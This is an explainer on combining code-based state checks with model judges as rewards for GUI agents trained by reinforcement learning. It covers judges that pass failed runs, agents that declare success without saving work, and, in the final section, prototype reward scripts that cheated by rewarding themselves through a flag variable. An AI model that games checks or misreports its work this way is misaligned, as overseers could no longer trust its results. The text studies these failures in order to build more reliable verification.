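# Combining state checks and model judges in rewards for GUI agents

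## Why the reward for a GUI agent needs two kinds of verifier

A GUI agent is a model that completes tasks by reading a screen and clicking, typing and making gestures. Given an instruction in ordinary language, such as "export this presentation as a PNG file to the desktop", it looks at a screenshot, chooses an action, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. Because it works through the same windows and buttons as a person, it can use software that has no programming interface.

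Developers usually start by training GUI agents on recorded demonstrations. But interfaces change after the recording, and an agent's small errors in copying the demonstrations add up over a long task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons for adding reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training strengthens what it did in successful attempts. The attempts take place on emulated phones, virtual desktops and browsers that a program can reset to a saved starting point. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up at Alibaba that runs up to 512 Android emulators at once on ten servers.

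A run is one attempt at a task, with its recorded screenshots and actions. When it ends, the device is in a final state, which covers everything on it, including files, settings and databases that no screenshot shows. A verifier then decides whether the run succeeded, and its answer is typically a single 1 or 0. Hu and colleagues estimate that a run lasts 50 to 200 steps, and the agent learns only from the answer at the end.

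### From a verdict to a training signal

The dominant method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy (the agent while it is in training) attempts the same task several times, and the verifier scores each run. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an average attempt would go. GRPO needs no critic because the other runs in the group supply the average. *UI-Mem* (2026), a paper on training phone agents, applies the method to whole GUI runs. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of run $i$ is

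$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Many implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. The update then makes the policy's actions more likely in runs with a positive advantage and less likely in runs with a negative one, in proportion to $A_i$. Clipping keeps each update small. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, further change no longer improves the objective once the new policy makes a piece of output 1.3 times or 0.8 times as likely as the old policy did.

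Every step of a run gets the same $A_i$, so if the verifier passes a forty-step run that contains one fatal mistake, training reinforces the mistake along with the other thirty-nine steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) aims to fix this.

One wrong label can change the advantages of other runs in the same group. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, A and B complete the task and the other six fail. With correct labels, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The table gives the advantages for the correct labels and for each of two labeling mistakes.

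| Verifier's labels | Run A (succeeded) | Run B (succeeded) | Run C (failed) | Runs D to H (failed), each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| C passed by mistake | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| B failed by mistake | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

When the verifier wrongly passes C, the policy learns to imitate C as strongly as it imitates A and B. The two real successes lose a quarter of their weight, and runs D to H are penalized more heavily although they haven't changed. When the verifier wrongly fails B, the policy learns to avoid a route that works.

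Groups in which nearly every run has the same outcome are especially sensitive to verifier errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the small standard deviation in these groups makes the advantages larger. If all eight runs in a group fail and the verifier marks them all as failures, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes for software-engineering agents. If the verifier passes one of those runs by mistake, that run gets +2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight, and the group's entire training signal comes from the error. In a group of 16, the size Zhou and colleagues settled on, the same mistake gives the run +3.87. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that near-binary rewards in GUI training frequently produce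 groups with little or no spread.

When no run in a group succeeds, Zhou and colleagues add successful runs from a store that holds the eight most recent for each task. This preserves the training signal, but a failed run that the verifier wrongly passed could also enter the store and be reused.

Random mistakes partly cancel over many groups, but systematic ones do not. If a verifier always passes a certain kind of failure, it rewards the policy for that failure, and the policy will produce more of it.

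### One task, two bodies of evidence

Verifiers for GUI agents come in two basic kinds, and they differ in what they can look at. A state check is code that reads the final state and returns pass or fail. A passive judge is a language or vision-language model that decides from the recorded run alone. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, write the two as functions:

$$r_{\text{check}} = F_T(S_{\text{env}}), \qquad r_{\text{judge}} = G_\theta(T, S_{\text{traj}}).$$

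Here $T$ is the task, $S_{\text{env}}$ the state of the device after the run, $S_{\text{traj}}$ the screenshots, and $\theta$ the judge's weights. $T$ is a subscript in the check because each new task needs a new function, while the judge takes $T$ as an input, so one function covers every task that can be described in words.

Shi and colleagues use the export task as their example. The agent has a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress and must save it as `res.png` on the desktop. A state check could look for a file of that name in the desktop folder, confirm that it is a PNG image, and compare the picture with a reference export. It doesn't matter whether the agent used the menu, a keyboard shortcut or a terminal command. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of desktop and mobile work, scores the final state because most instructions can be carried out in many valid ways.

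A passive judge gets the instruction and the screenshots. It sees the Impress window both before and after the run, and in the later screenshot the window probably hides the desktop. If the recording includes the export dialog, the judge can read the file name and perhaps the folder, but it has to infer whether the file was saved in the right place. The last screenshot would look much the same if the dialog had pointed at Documents or the program had failed to write the file.

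A state check is therefore clearly better for this task, but writing one is difficult. For *OSWorld* (2024), a widely used desktop benchmark, the developers wrote evaluation scripts task by task. One script reads the browser's cookies to see whether the agent deleted those from Amazon, while others fetch a file from the virtual machine or cloud storage and test its contents. To access the data, the developers had to interpret the programs' internal files, open debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player, and build extensions for the VS Code editor. *OS-MAP* (2025) describes this kind of work as substantial reverse engineering. Some applications remain inaccessible to state checks. *MobileGym* (2026) contrasts the AndroidWorld benchmark, which checks 116 tasks through Android's debugging interface, with A3, which covers 20 mainstream apps from Google's store and uses a model judge because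 their content keeps changing.

A check can also be wrong. Its author decides in advance what success looks like, and an agent may succeed in some other way. If the check for `res.png` compares pixels and the agent exports at a higher resolution, a good file fails. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that the scripts of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, had string-parsing bugs and requirements that did not match the instructions. They had to repair the scripts before using them as a reference. Scripts can be too lenient as well. An agent told to buy the cheapest product of some kind can pass by buying the first search result without comparing prices, if that happens to be the cheapest, because the script tests only whether the right item was bought.

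An agent can also do damage elsewhere on the device. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of 272 labelled desktop runs from the Youtu-Agent Team, fails a run that makes harmful changes nobody asked for. A check that reads only `res.png` would not detect that the agent had deleted a slide from the original presentation.

The judge has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It needs no new code and copes with many routes to a result, but it sees only what is on the screen. Shi and colleagues sorted the 321 desktop runs in their benchmark by the evidence needed to judge them. That evidence is a generated file for 192 runs and a hidden setting or configuration for 89, while the screen is typically enough for only 40. They built the benchmark to stress hidden evidence, so these proportions are a poor guide to what users ask for, but the cases are ordinary. In one run, the agent filled in a spreadsheet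 column from the command line, and the open spreadsheet window did not refresh. The judge failed this correct run because the screenshot showed the old values. In another, the user wanted VLC's minimal interface to persist after a restart. The screen showed the interface, but whether it would persist depended on a line in a configuration file.

Model judges also make errors that hidden state does not explain. The Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 errors by model judges and attributed 35.8% to faulty reasoning and 30.2% to misreading the screen.

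### Counting the errors

The first reinforcement-learning systems of this kind used judges alone. DigiRL, in 2024, trained phone agents this way and showed a substantial advantage over training on demonstrations only; DistRL, also for phones, and WebRL, for websites, soon followed. Shi and colleagues class the reward models of all three as passive judges, and they ran them on their 321 runs. The result for DigiRL's judge makes a convenient confusion table, a count of verdicts against reference labels:

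| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: success | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| Reference: failure | 8 | 142 | 150 |
| Total | 118 | 203 | 321 |

The 8 false positives are failed runs that receive a reward, and the 61 false negatives are successful runs that receive none. Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of runs on which the verifier matches the reference, here (110 + 142) / 321, or 78.5%. Precision is the share of rewarded runs that succeeded, 110 / 118, or 93.2%. Recall is the share of successful runs that were rewarded, 110 / 171, or 64.3%.

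Each of these figures is misleading by itself. WebRL's judge reached 100% precision on the same benchmark by approving only one run out of 321. Where 78% of runs fail, a verifier that rejects everything has 78% agreement but is useless for training. The true-negative rate is the share of failed runs that the verifier rejects, which is 142 of 150, or 94.7%, for DigiRL's judge.

This benchmark takes its reference labels from task-specific scripts, so when a script is wrong and the judge is right, the disagreement is counted as the judge's error.

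### The judge's bias towards approval

Andrade and colleagues, who tested more models on more runs, found that judges accepted failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones, the reverse of what those figures suggest. They took about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, where the agent had succeeded in 47% of tasks, and OSWorld, where a different agent had succeeded in 22%. Each judge saw a full run as screenshots paired with actions and labelled it a success, partial success or failure, with only success earning a reward. Across 14 model configurations, the judges recognised between 80% and 96% of the successful runs but only between 34% and 78% of the failed ones. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to validate whatever the agent did agreement bias.

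The usual remedies did little to stop judges from accepting failed runs. On VisualWebArena, the baseline judge rejected 47% of failed runs. A majority vote over several samples raised that to 48%, extended reasoning to 55%, and a rubric written for the benchmark to 53%. Asking for a plain success-or-failure verdict lowered it to 36%. Voting barely helped because each sample had only about a 48% chance of being correct on a failed run, so the majority was also right about half the time. The judges also gave reasons for their wrong verdicts, so a persuasive explanation is not evidence that a verdict is right.

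How much a judge's errors affect training depends on how often the policy succeeds. On OSWorld, the baseline judge recognised 97% of successes and rejected 63% of failures. With 22% of runs succeeding, those rates imply a precision of about 43%, so more than half of all rewards would go to failed runs. For a task the policy completes one time in twenty, the same rates imply a precision of 12%. That second figure is probably too low, because Andrade and colleagues also found the bias milder on runs by weaker agents, whose failures are easier to spot. Still, a judge's rewards are least reliable on the hard tasks where a policy has most to learn.

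Changing the order of work did help. In the method that Andrade and colleagues propose, the model first describes what a completed task should look like, given only the instruction and the initial screenshot. It then reads the run and judges it against that description. On OSWorld, this raised the share of failures rejected from 63% to 81% and lowered recall from 97% to 92%. The implied precision rises from 43% to 58%, which still leaves about two in five rewards undeserved.

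The passive judges in Shi and colleagues' benchmark erred the other way. Three of the four wrongly approved at most 6% of failed runs but missed at least a third of the successful ones. The threshold is one likely reason. Shi and colleagues count a run as a success only when the judge's score exceeds 0.8, and a judge that cannot see the decisive file tends to give an intermediate score. In their examples, a screenshot-only judge built on GPT-5.5 gave 0.75 both to the VLC run and to a run that had correctly filled in the recipients of an e-mail, so both count as failures. Andrade and colleagues also discard partial successes, yet their judges rarely did so. The prompts, the models and the share of hidden evidence differ too, and neither study separates these factors.

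The bias towards approval is therefore strong but not universal. When a passive judge lacks evidence, its verdict is a guess, and the prompt and threshold partly determine whether it approves or rejects. Anyone who reuses a judge from a published system should count its false positives and false negatives separately, on runs from their own policy.

### Ways of combining the two

A model judge can assess more than a code-based state check can, but it makes more mistakes. Hu and colleagues think this trade-off is pushing the field towards composite rewards, and developers have combined the two kinds of verifier in several ways.

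The simplest way to combine the two verifiers is to divide the tasks between them. Zhou and colleagues write rule-based checks with full access to the emulator for tasks that have clear success criteria, and use a model judge for tasks whose rules would take too much work to write. Only one verifier scores each run, so the judge's errors affect only the tasks assigned to it.

Another approach reduces the work of coding checks by having a language model write each check along with its task, so that thousands of new tasks come with their own $F_T$. Any misreading by the model then goes into the code and affects every run of that task in the same direction, so the method must include auditing.

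A builder can also give the judge more evidence. An inspecting judge queries or operates the device after the run, for example by listing the desktop folder, opening `res.png`, or reading VLC's configuration file. Shi and colleagues built one, and on their 321 runs it agreed with the scripts more often than any passive judge did. In their notation, the judge keeps $T$ as an input and gains access to $S_{\text{env}}$.

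Finally, a state check and a model judge can evaluate the same run. For the export task, code could confirm that `res.png` exists and is a valid image, and a judge could decide whether it shows the right slide. Requiring both to approve a run means accepting fewer failed runs but rejecting more successful ones. The tradeoff depends on whether the two verifiers make mistakes on the same runs.

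## Deciding which tasks get a state check and which get a judge

For each task in the training pool, the choice between a state check and a model judge depends on whether the outcome is stored anywhere, whether code can read it there, how many end states would count as success, and how much work it takes to write the check.

### Choosing a verifier for a whole task

Many GUI tasks leave a trace that code can look for. Hu and colleagues list changed web addresses, altered page contents, the state of a form and database changes. Other tasks, such as finding out which of two trains is faster, leave no such trace. The result is a sentence in the agent's last message, and a verifier needs a reference answer to compare it with. Some outcomes are stored only at the last step. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that the agent repeatedly declares success without saving an edit or sending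 a message. If an edit is unsaved, code that reads the saved file marks the run as failed, while the screenshots may show everything the user asked for.

The test harness can cancel that advantage. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks whose harness tries to save the work after the agent stops, in applications where saving matters. This keeps correct work from failing only because it wasn't saved. But if the instruction included saving, the harness may have done the last step for the agent.

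Whether code can read a stored outcome depends mostly on who runs the software. On an emulator with root access (unrestricted rights over the operating system), a script can open any app's database. If the builder also hosts the app's server, the script can read that too. For MAI-UI, Zhou and colleagues used rooted emulators, assembled more than 35 applications, including the chat program Mattermost and the social network Mastodon, and hosted the servers themselves, so they could set the starting data and verify the result exactly. On a physical phone with commercial apps, an order or a comment is stored on a company's server, which the script can't read.

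Sometimes code could check a task's outcome, but nobody has written the query yet. Wei and colleagues let their task generator propose goals without showing it the existing queries. They keep a goal if an existing query covers it, and write a new query if the application exposes the necessary state.

A task suits a state check when a rule can describe its acceptable end states, even if there are many. "Add a meeting with Ana to tomorrow's calendar" has many correct results, but a check can look for any event on that date that names Ana. "Write a friendly reply declining the invitation" needs a judge because no rule separates the many good replies from the bad ones. A check also shouldn't depend on how the agent reached the end state. Qwen-UI-Agent can run shell commands without opening a terminal window, so its developers record those commands in the shell history. Otherwise, checks that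 inspect the terminal would fail correct runs.

Most of the work of building state checks is done per application rather than per task. OpenComputer covers 33 applications with an average of 17.7 queries each, and its tasks average 6.9 checks. About 580 queries therefore support 6,900 checks, so each query is used roughly twelve times. The first task in an application takes much more work to check than the fiftieth, so a judge makes most sense for an application that contributes only a handful of tasks. Qwen-UI-Agent reports that writing and validating checks remained slow even when stronger models did it, while judges became more accurate as models improved. A builder can also leave a task out of reinforcement learning, since training doesn't need every possible task.

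These examples show how the criteria combine:

| Task | Where the outcome is | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on dark mode in an emulator | A system setting | State check |
| Post a message in a self-hosted chat app | A database the builder controls | State check |
| Add an item to the cart in a commercial shopping app | A company's server | Judge with screenshots |
| Find the record label of a band | The agent's answer | Language model with a reference answer |
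| Draw an arrow between two boxes | A saved diagram, readable in part | Check for the boxes, judge for the arrow |

### Choosing a verifier for each condition

The last task in the table shows why it is often better to choose between a state check and a judge separately for each completion condition, meaning each concrete requirement that must hold in the final state. Suppose the user wants a Draw.io diagram with two labelled boxes joined by an arrow, saved in a certain folder. Code can confirm that the file is there and contains the boxes, the labels and a connector. Wei and colleagues found it hard to establish from the file alone, with high confidence, that the arrow joins the right two boxes in the intended way, but someone looking at the picture can tell at once. Alignment and spatial layout are similarly hard to check from the file, because file formats record them only in part.

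Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one condition of this kind. They marked those conditions for visual judgment by a model, but left the tasks out of the benchmark and all reported results so that every score would be reproducible. They use the 17 tasks only for diagnosis and plan to release them for work on hybrid verification. OpenComputer therefore shows one way to route conditions, but has no evidence on how well the routed tasks work as rewards.

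Seventeen tasks is few compared with 1,000, but the count probably understates how often users want something visual. When Wei and colleagues fill gaps in an application's coverage, they prioritize features that code can check reliably. A pool built from users' requests would not be filtered this way.

Their comparison of verifiers can be used to estimate how much routing by condition could gain. Human annotators, a model judge and the final checks all scored the same 120 runs against the same lists of conditions. The checks agreed with the annotators on 97.3% of individual conditions and the judge on 92.2%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all conditions right on a task with seven, about the average, is 83% when code checks them all, 57% when the judge decides them all, and 78% when code checks six and the judge decides one.

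The judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The 92.2% comes from conditions that code could check, and the judge may do better on an arrow it can see. A wrong verdict also doesn't always change the task's result, since a failed run often fails several conditions. Even so, the arithmetic supports sending the judge only the one condition that needs it and checking the other six with code.

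### What MAI-UI's 83% covers

MAI-UI, a family of phone agents that Alibaba presented in December 2025, uses either rule-based checks or a passive judge for each task. The choice depends partly on how much work it takes to write the rules, so a task can go to the judge even when its outcome is readable.

Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for repetition to the verifier's 1 or 0. It covers repetition ranging from a single repeated action to a cycle of three to five actions. Actions of the same type with different parameters, such as taps on three different items, are not penalized. Code can find loops in the list of actions, so the penalty doesn't require judging whether the task succeeded. It could also help the policy learn from a group in which every run failed but only some got stuck in a loop.

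Zhou and colleagues report that this hybrid verification agrees with human annotators 83% of the time. They do not break the figure down by verifier. For a mixed pool, agreement is a weighted average:

$$A = w\,a_{\text{check}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{judge}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of runs that state checks score, and each $a$ is a verifier's agreement with people on the runs assigned to it. Zhou and colleagues give $A$ but not the other three numbers. OpenComputer's checks matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 runs, so 94.2% is a plausible value for $a_{\text{check}}$. The table shows what the judge's agreement would have to be for the total to be 83%.

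| Share of runs scored by checks | Judge's agreement, if checks agree 94.2% of the time | Judge's agreement, if checks are always right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79% | 77% |
| 50% | 72% | 66% |
| 75% | 50% | 32% |

The first row is close to the 79.2% (95 of 120 runs) that OpenComputer's own judge achieved. In the bottom row, the judge would be no better than a coin toss, or much worse. It is therefore unlikely that checks scored three quarters of the runs, but an even split would fit the 83%. Readers who take 83% as the reliability of every label probably trust the labels from checks too little and those from the judge too much.

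The figure also does not separate false positives from false negatives. If the annotators worked from the same screenshots as the judge, they would have missed the same hidden state, and agreement would overstate the judge's accuracy.

The formula is more useful before training, when a builder can measure its parts. With OpenComputer's figures, a pool in which checks score 70% of runs would reach about 90% agreement, and each further 10% of runs moved from the judge to checks would add 1.5 points. But the judge's 79.2% agreement comes from tasks that all have checkable outcomes. A judge may do better if it scores only visual tasks, or worse if it scores tasks with complicated hidden state, so the builder has to measure its agreement on a labelled sample of the tasks it will score.

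### UI-TARS-2 assigns verifiers by domain

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, from September 2025, has three main kinds of training task, each with its own verifier. For small browser games, a short script reads variables such as the score, level and remaining lives from the running game, without needing a screenshot (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025).

For web questions, the team generates puzzles with reference answers from sources such as Wikipedia, and GPT-4o decides whether the agent's answer matches the reference. The team classes these tasks as deterministically verifiable, which is generous because a language model gives the verdict. Still, the model's job is much narrower than judging a run, because it compares two short texts and doesn't have to interpret screenshots. A lucky guess would also pass this check. To reduce that risk, the team discards questions that a model can answer from prior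 knowledge or with a single search.

The remaining tasks ask the agent to operate 690 ordinary websites and have neither a script nor a reference answer. UI-TARS-2 scores these runs itself, after further training on annotated data for this purpose. This outcome model reads the full text history of the run but only the last five screenshots, to fit the context window. If the decisive step came earlier, the model must judge that step from text alone, and part of that text is the agent's own account of what it did. Because the outcome model is built from the policy, it may also misread the same icons.

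On 300 runs labelled by people, the outcome model reached an F1 score of 83.8. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The team adds that the false positive rate is still relatively high but doesn't report it, and it can't be calculated from F1 alone. Precision and recall of 83.8% each would give the reported F1, as would 75% precision with 95% recall. If half of the 300 runs succeeded, the judge would wrongly reward about 24 of the 150 failures in the first case and about 48 in the second. F1 also ignores failures that the judge correctly rejects. On a set where 72% of runs succeeded, a judge that approved everything would score about the same 83.8.

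The UI-TARS-2 team argues that the false positives do limited harm because a failed run usually contains many correct steps, and the reward for those outweighs the reward for the mistakes. This is plausible for near misses but much less convincing for a run that did everything right except the step the user cared about. The team offers this explanation without an experiment that isolates the effect.

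UI-TARS-2 also runs reinforcement learning separately for each domain, starting from the same model, and then averages the weights of the resulting models. The team does this because it considers joint training across such different domains unstable and expensive. As a side effect, no training run mixes the outcome model's rewards on websites with the game scripts' rewards.

### What UI-Venus-1.5 and Qwen-UI-Agent disclose

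Ant Group's UI-Venus-1.5 divides tasks much as MAI-UI does. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes querying system interfaces when the outcome is a web redirect, a specific file or a changed setting. A multimodal model judges tasks that are semantically ambiguous and have prominent visual feedback, using the task and the final screenshot. For a two-part task, such as sending a message and then setting an alarm, that screenshot may show only the alarm.

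The team discloses little else about the verifiers. Its account of the reward doesn't name the judge model, its accuracy or the share of tasks it scores. The formula for the reward is public, however:

$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} \cdot R_{\text{comp}} \cdot \eta^{\frac{T-T_{\min}}{T_{\min}}} - \lambda\, n$$

$T$ is the number of steps in the run, $T_{\min}$ is the number in the group's shortest successful run, and $n$ is the number of outputs that the system can't parse as actions. $R_{\text{comp}}$ is the reward for completing the task, and $\eta$, which is at most 1, reduces it for longer runs.

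The length term makes it worse for a judge to pass a failed run that ended early. Suppose an agent gives up after 5 steps, the judge passes the run, and another run completes the task in 15 steps. The failed run sets $T_{\min}$ to 5, so the exponent for the successful run is 2. If $\eta$ were 0.8, the successful run would earn 64% of the completion reward and the failed run would earn all of it. With correct labels, the 15-step run would have set $T_{\min}$ and earned the full amount. A builder who wants to reward short runs could apply the length term only to tasks with state checks.

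*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the September 2026 successor to UI-Venus-1.5 and refers back to that model for reinforcement learning. Its training overview includes only offline reinforcement learning, in which the reward compares each action with a recorded correct one, so the run as a whole doesn't need to be judged.

The Qwen-UI-Agent team discloses much more, and it assigns verifiers by training stage. For supervised fine-tuning, a judge picks the useful steps out of both successful and failed runs, including steps where the agent recovers from a mistake. The team reports, without giving figures, that training on these steps worked at least as well as training on complete runs selected by state checks. For online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from its own new attempts, the team uses about 10,000 tasks with state checks written by coding agents. This makes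 sense because a wrong label in supervised training adds a bad example, while in GRPO it also changes the advantages of the other runs in the group.

The team doesn't report how often its 10,000 checks agree with people. It does compare AutoJudge, a panel of five model judges that votes on runs from physical phones, with expert labels, and the two matched on 92.8% of 666 runs. But AutoJudge scores the team's benchmark, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the training reward. The team also uses physical phones for online reinforcement learning, and it acknowledges that real apps usually offer no programmatic way to verify a result. Its reward formula covers only state checks, so it is unclear how runs in those apps get their reward.

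AutoJudge can return "environment error" as well as pass or fail, for cases such as an expired login or a lost connection. This is worth copying for training because when a state check finds no file, the result doesn't show whether the agent or the network failed, and a reward of 0 for a network failure would penalize correct actions.

### Mixed verifiers and the choice of training tasks

Zhou and colleagues also use verdicts to decide which tasks the policy practises. They sort tasks into four bands by the policy's current success rate: frontier (0–25%), exploration (25–50%), near-mastery (50–75%) and exploitation (75–100%). Sampling favours easier tasks early in training and moves towards harder ones as success rates rise. The points that follow about this curriculum are inferred from the published design and from how GRPO works, and none of the teams reports them as findings.

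In GRPO, all runs in a group attempt the same task and the same verifier scores them, so using a lenient judge on some tasks and stricter verifiers on others does not by itself distort comparisons within a group. If the judge added the same amount to every score, the group's mean would rise by that amount, the standard deviation would stay the same, and every advantage would be unchanged.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, leniency is usually less even, because the judge passes some failures and rejects others. The wrongly passed runs get a positive advantage, but the harm is limited to that task's group. If the wrong passes are random among the failures and the judge passes successes more often than failures, real successes still earn more on average.

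A curriculum compares tasks with each other, so it compares the verdicts of different verifiers. Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate on a task, $r$ the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of failed runs that it passes. The measured success rate is

$$q = rp + f(1-p) = f + (r-f)\,p.$$

The baseline judge that Andrade and colleagues tested on OSWorld passed 97% of successes and wrongly passed 37% of failures. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge's pass rate is therefore $q = 0.37 + 0.60p$. The table applies this formula to MAI-UI's bands. An accurate state check would measure $p$ itself.

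| True success rate | Band with an accurate check | Rate measured by the judge | Band with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Frontier | 37% | Exploration |
| 10% | Frontier | 43% | Exploration |
| 30% | Exploration | 55% | Near-mastery |
| 70% | Near-mastery | 79% | Exploitation |

On average, no task with this judge would ever appear in the frontier band, even if the policy had never completed it. Judged tasks would look easier than they are, so the curriculum would select too many of them early in training, when the policy is weakest and the largest share of the judge's rewards goes to failed runs. Later, it would drop them too soon because they would look nearly learned.

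The distortion could be even larger. Zhou and colleagues measure success as pass@K, which commonly means the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts passes. If they use it that way, then with this judge and five attempts, a task the policy never completes would have a measured success rate of 90% and fall in the exploitation band.

A strict judge causes the opposite problem. DigiRL's judge passed 64% of successful runs in the tests by Shi and colleagues, so it would leave a fully mastered task in the near-mastery band indefinitely, and the policy would keep attempting it.

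Qwen-UI-Agent's curriculum also depends on success rates. Tasks with intermediate rates get the full number of attempts, while unsolved and mastered tasks get a few for monitoring. An unsolved task moves up to the full number once it starts to produce successes, so a lenient judge would quickly move up impossible tasks. A defective state check usually passes or fails every attempt, and the curriculum limits the harm in both cases because tasks with uniform results get few attempts.

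A builder who wants to keep both a judge and a success-rate curriculum can correct the measured rate. Rearranging the formula gives $p = (q - f)/(r - f)$, the correction epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Each verifier needs a labelled sample to estimate $r$ and $f$, and a new sample from time to time, because a judge's error rates change as the policy changes. The correction also magnifies noise. With 16 runs and a measured rate of 43%, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 21 points, nearly the width of a band. Pooling 160 runs reduces it to about 7.

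UI-Venus-1.5 avoids most of this problem by sorting tasks by their expected number of steps: up to 10, 11 to 20, and more than 20. Step counts measure difficulty more crudely than success rates do, and they don't change as the policy improves. But a lenient judge can't affect them unless the builder estimates them from runs the judge passed.

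## Having a language model write the checks for synthesized tasks

Writing state checks by hand takes too much work to cover most tasks in a training pool. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate that one training task takes an expert hours to create, because the instruction, the starting state of the device and the reward code all have to fit together. At two hours each, the 32,112 tasks in their data set would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. Instead, they used coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs.

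The model's judgment is needed only once per task, when it writes the check, and the code then scores every run. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues trained on 10,858 of their tasks for 1,000 steps, with 128 tasks per step and 16 runs per task. That makes about two million scored runs, or roughly 190 per task, and a passive judge would have to read the screenshots from all of them.

A check that doesn't match its instruction can therefore give the same wrong verdict about 190 times, so much of the engineering in these pipelines goes into catching bad checks before training starts.

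### From an instruction to a tested check

The pipelines divide the work differently but follow much the same steps. A small spreadsheet task can illustrate them: "In `staff.xlsx`, give everyone with more than five years of service a 3% raise."

A model first proposes the instruction. To keep proposals varied, CUA-Gym builds a tree of each application's features and samples tasks from it. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points. CUA-Gym also sends back any instruction that shares more than half of its four-token sequences with an earlier one.

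A script then builds the initial state, here by creating and opening the workbook. Files that a language model invents tend to be short and uniform, which can make a task easier than its real counterpart. *UI-Mate* (2026), an August report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an open-weight GUI agent, describes a pipeline that retrieves a real document when it has a suitable one. The pipeline also varies wallpapers, desktop layouts and application settings so that the agent doesn't depend on one particular screen.

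Another script builds the reference state, in which the task is complete. It doesn't click through the interface. It opens the workbook with a Python library and writes in the new salaries. A model also writes the check, and the pipeline runs that check on both states. The Tencent team requires every task to satisfy an invariant:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1.$$

The check $R$ must fail on the initial state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and pass on the reference state $\mathcal{E}^*$. The first condition excludes checks that reward an agent for doing nothing, and tasks that the initial state already satisfies. The second excludes checks that crash, look in the wrong folder or require something that the reference state doesn't contain. Testing both conditions takes two executions of the check and no further judgment from a model.

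But two states are a small sample of the ways a run can end. Suppose the workbook lists Ana, with eight years of service and a salary of 50,000, Ben, with exactly five years and 40,000, and Cleo, with two years and 45,000. Only Ana should get a raise, to 51,500. A narrow check might test only Ana's new salary. Another check might be based on misreading "more than five years" as "at least five", so that it passes only if Ana's salary is 51,500, Ben's is 41,200 and Cleo's is unchanged.

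| Final state | Correct verdict | Narrow check | Misread check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a raise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ana has a raise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben have a raise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three have a raise | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow check satisfies the invariant if the reference state gives a raise to Ana alone. The misread check also satisfies it if the model that built the reference made the same mistake and raised Ben's salary. The misread check then rejects every correct run and rewards every run that repeats the misreading. The Tencent team notes that the reference and the reward can share a "semantic blind spot". It requires each check to satisfy the invariant before entering a separate audit, which uses new test states to find cases where the check accepts a wrong result or rejects a correct one.

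### Separating the author of the check from the author of the states

CUA-Gym tries to prevent shared mistakes by having one agent build the states and another write the check. An agent called the Orchestrator starts two virtual machines for each task. The Generator writes one script that builds the initial state on the first machine and another that builds the reference state on the second. The Discriminator breaks the task into smaller conditions and writes a reward script, which adds up points and returns a score between 0 and 1.

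The Orchestrator accepts the result if both of the Generator's scripts run without errors, the reference state scores exactly 1, the initial state scores exactly 0, and the reward script contains nothing from a list of forbidden patterns. Otherwise the Discriminator writes a review and the agents try again, for up to five rounds. Wang and colleagues found that most tasks that still fail after five rounds have ambiguous or unsolvable instructions, so they don't allow more rounds.

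The Discriminator runs in its own process and cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder. According to Wang and colleagues, when one agent writes both the construction script and the reward, the reward tends to repeat the construction steps instead of measuring whether the task is complete. In the salary example, the Generator's script might write the formula `=C2*1.03` into the salary column. A check author who had read that script might test for the formula and fail an agent that typed 51,500. Early prototypes without this barrier also produced reward scripts that cheated. One set a variable called `chart_verified` to true and then awarded half a point because the variable was true.

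The separation also exposes mistakes in the reference state. One task required two named scenarios in a workbook, optimistic and pessimistic, each with its own five values. The Generator put the pessimistic values in both. The independently written reward gave the reference 0.65 instead of 1, the review found the error, and the Generator corrected it in the second round. If the Generator had also written the check and copied the wrong values into it, the reference would have scored 1.

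Having different authors write the reference and the check could reduce the errors they share. As a rough calculation, if one author writes both and misreads 4% of instructions, both will contain the same error on 4% of tasks. If two authors each misread 4% independently, they make the same mistake on at most 0.16% of tasks.

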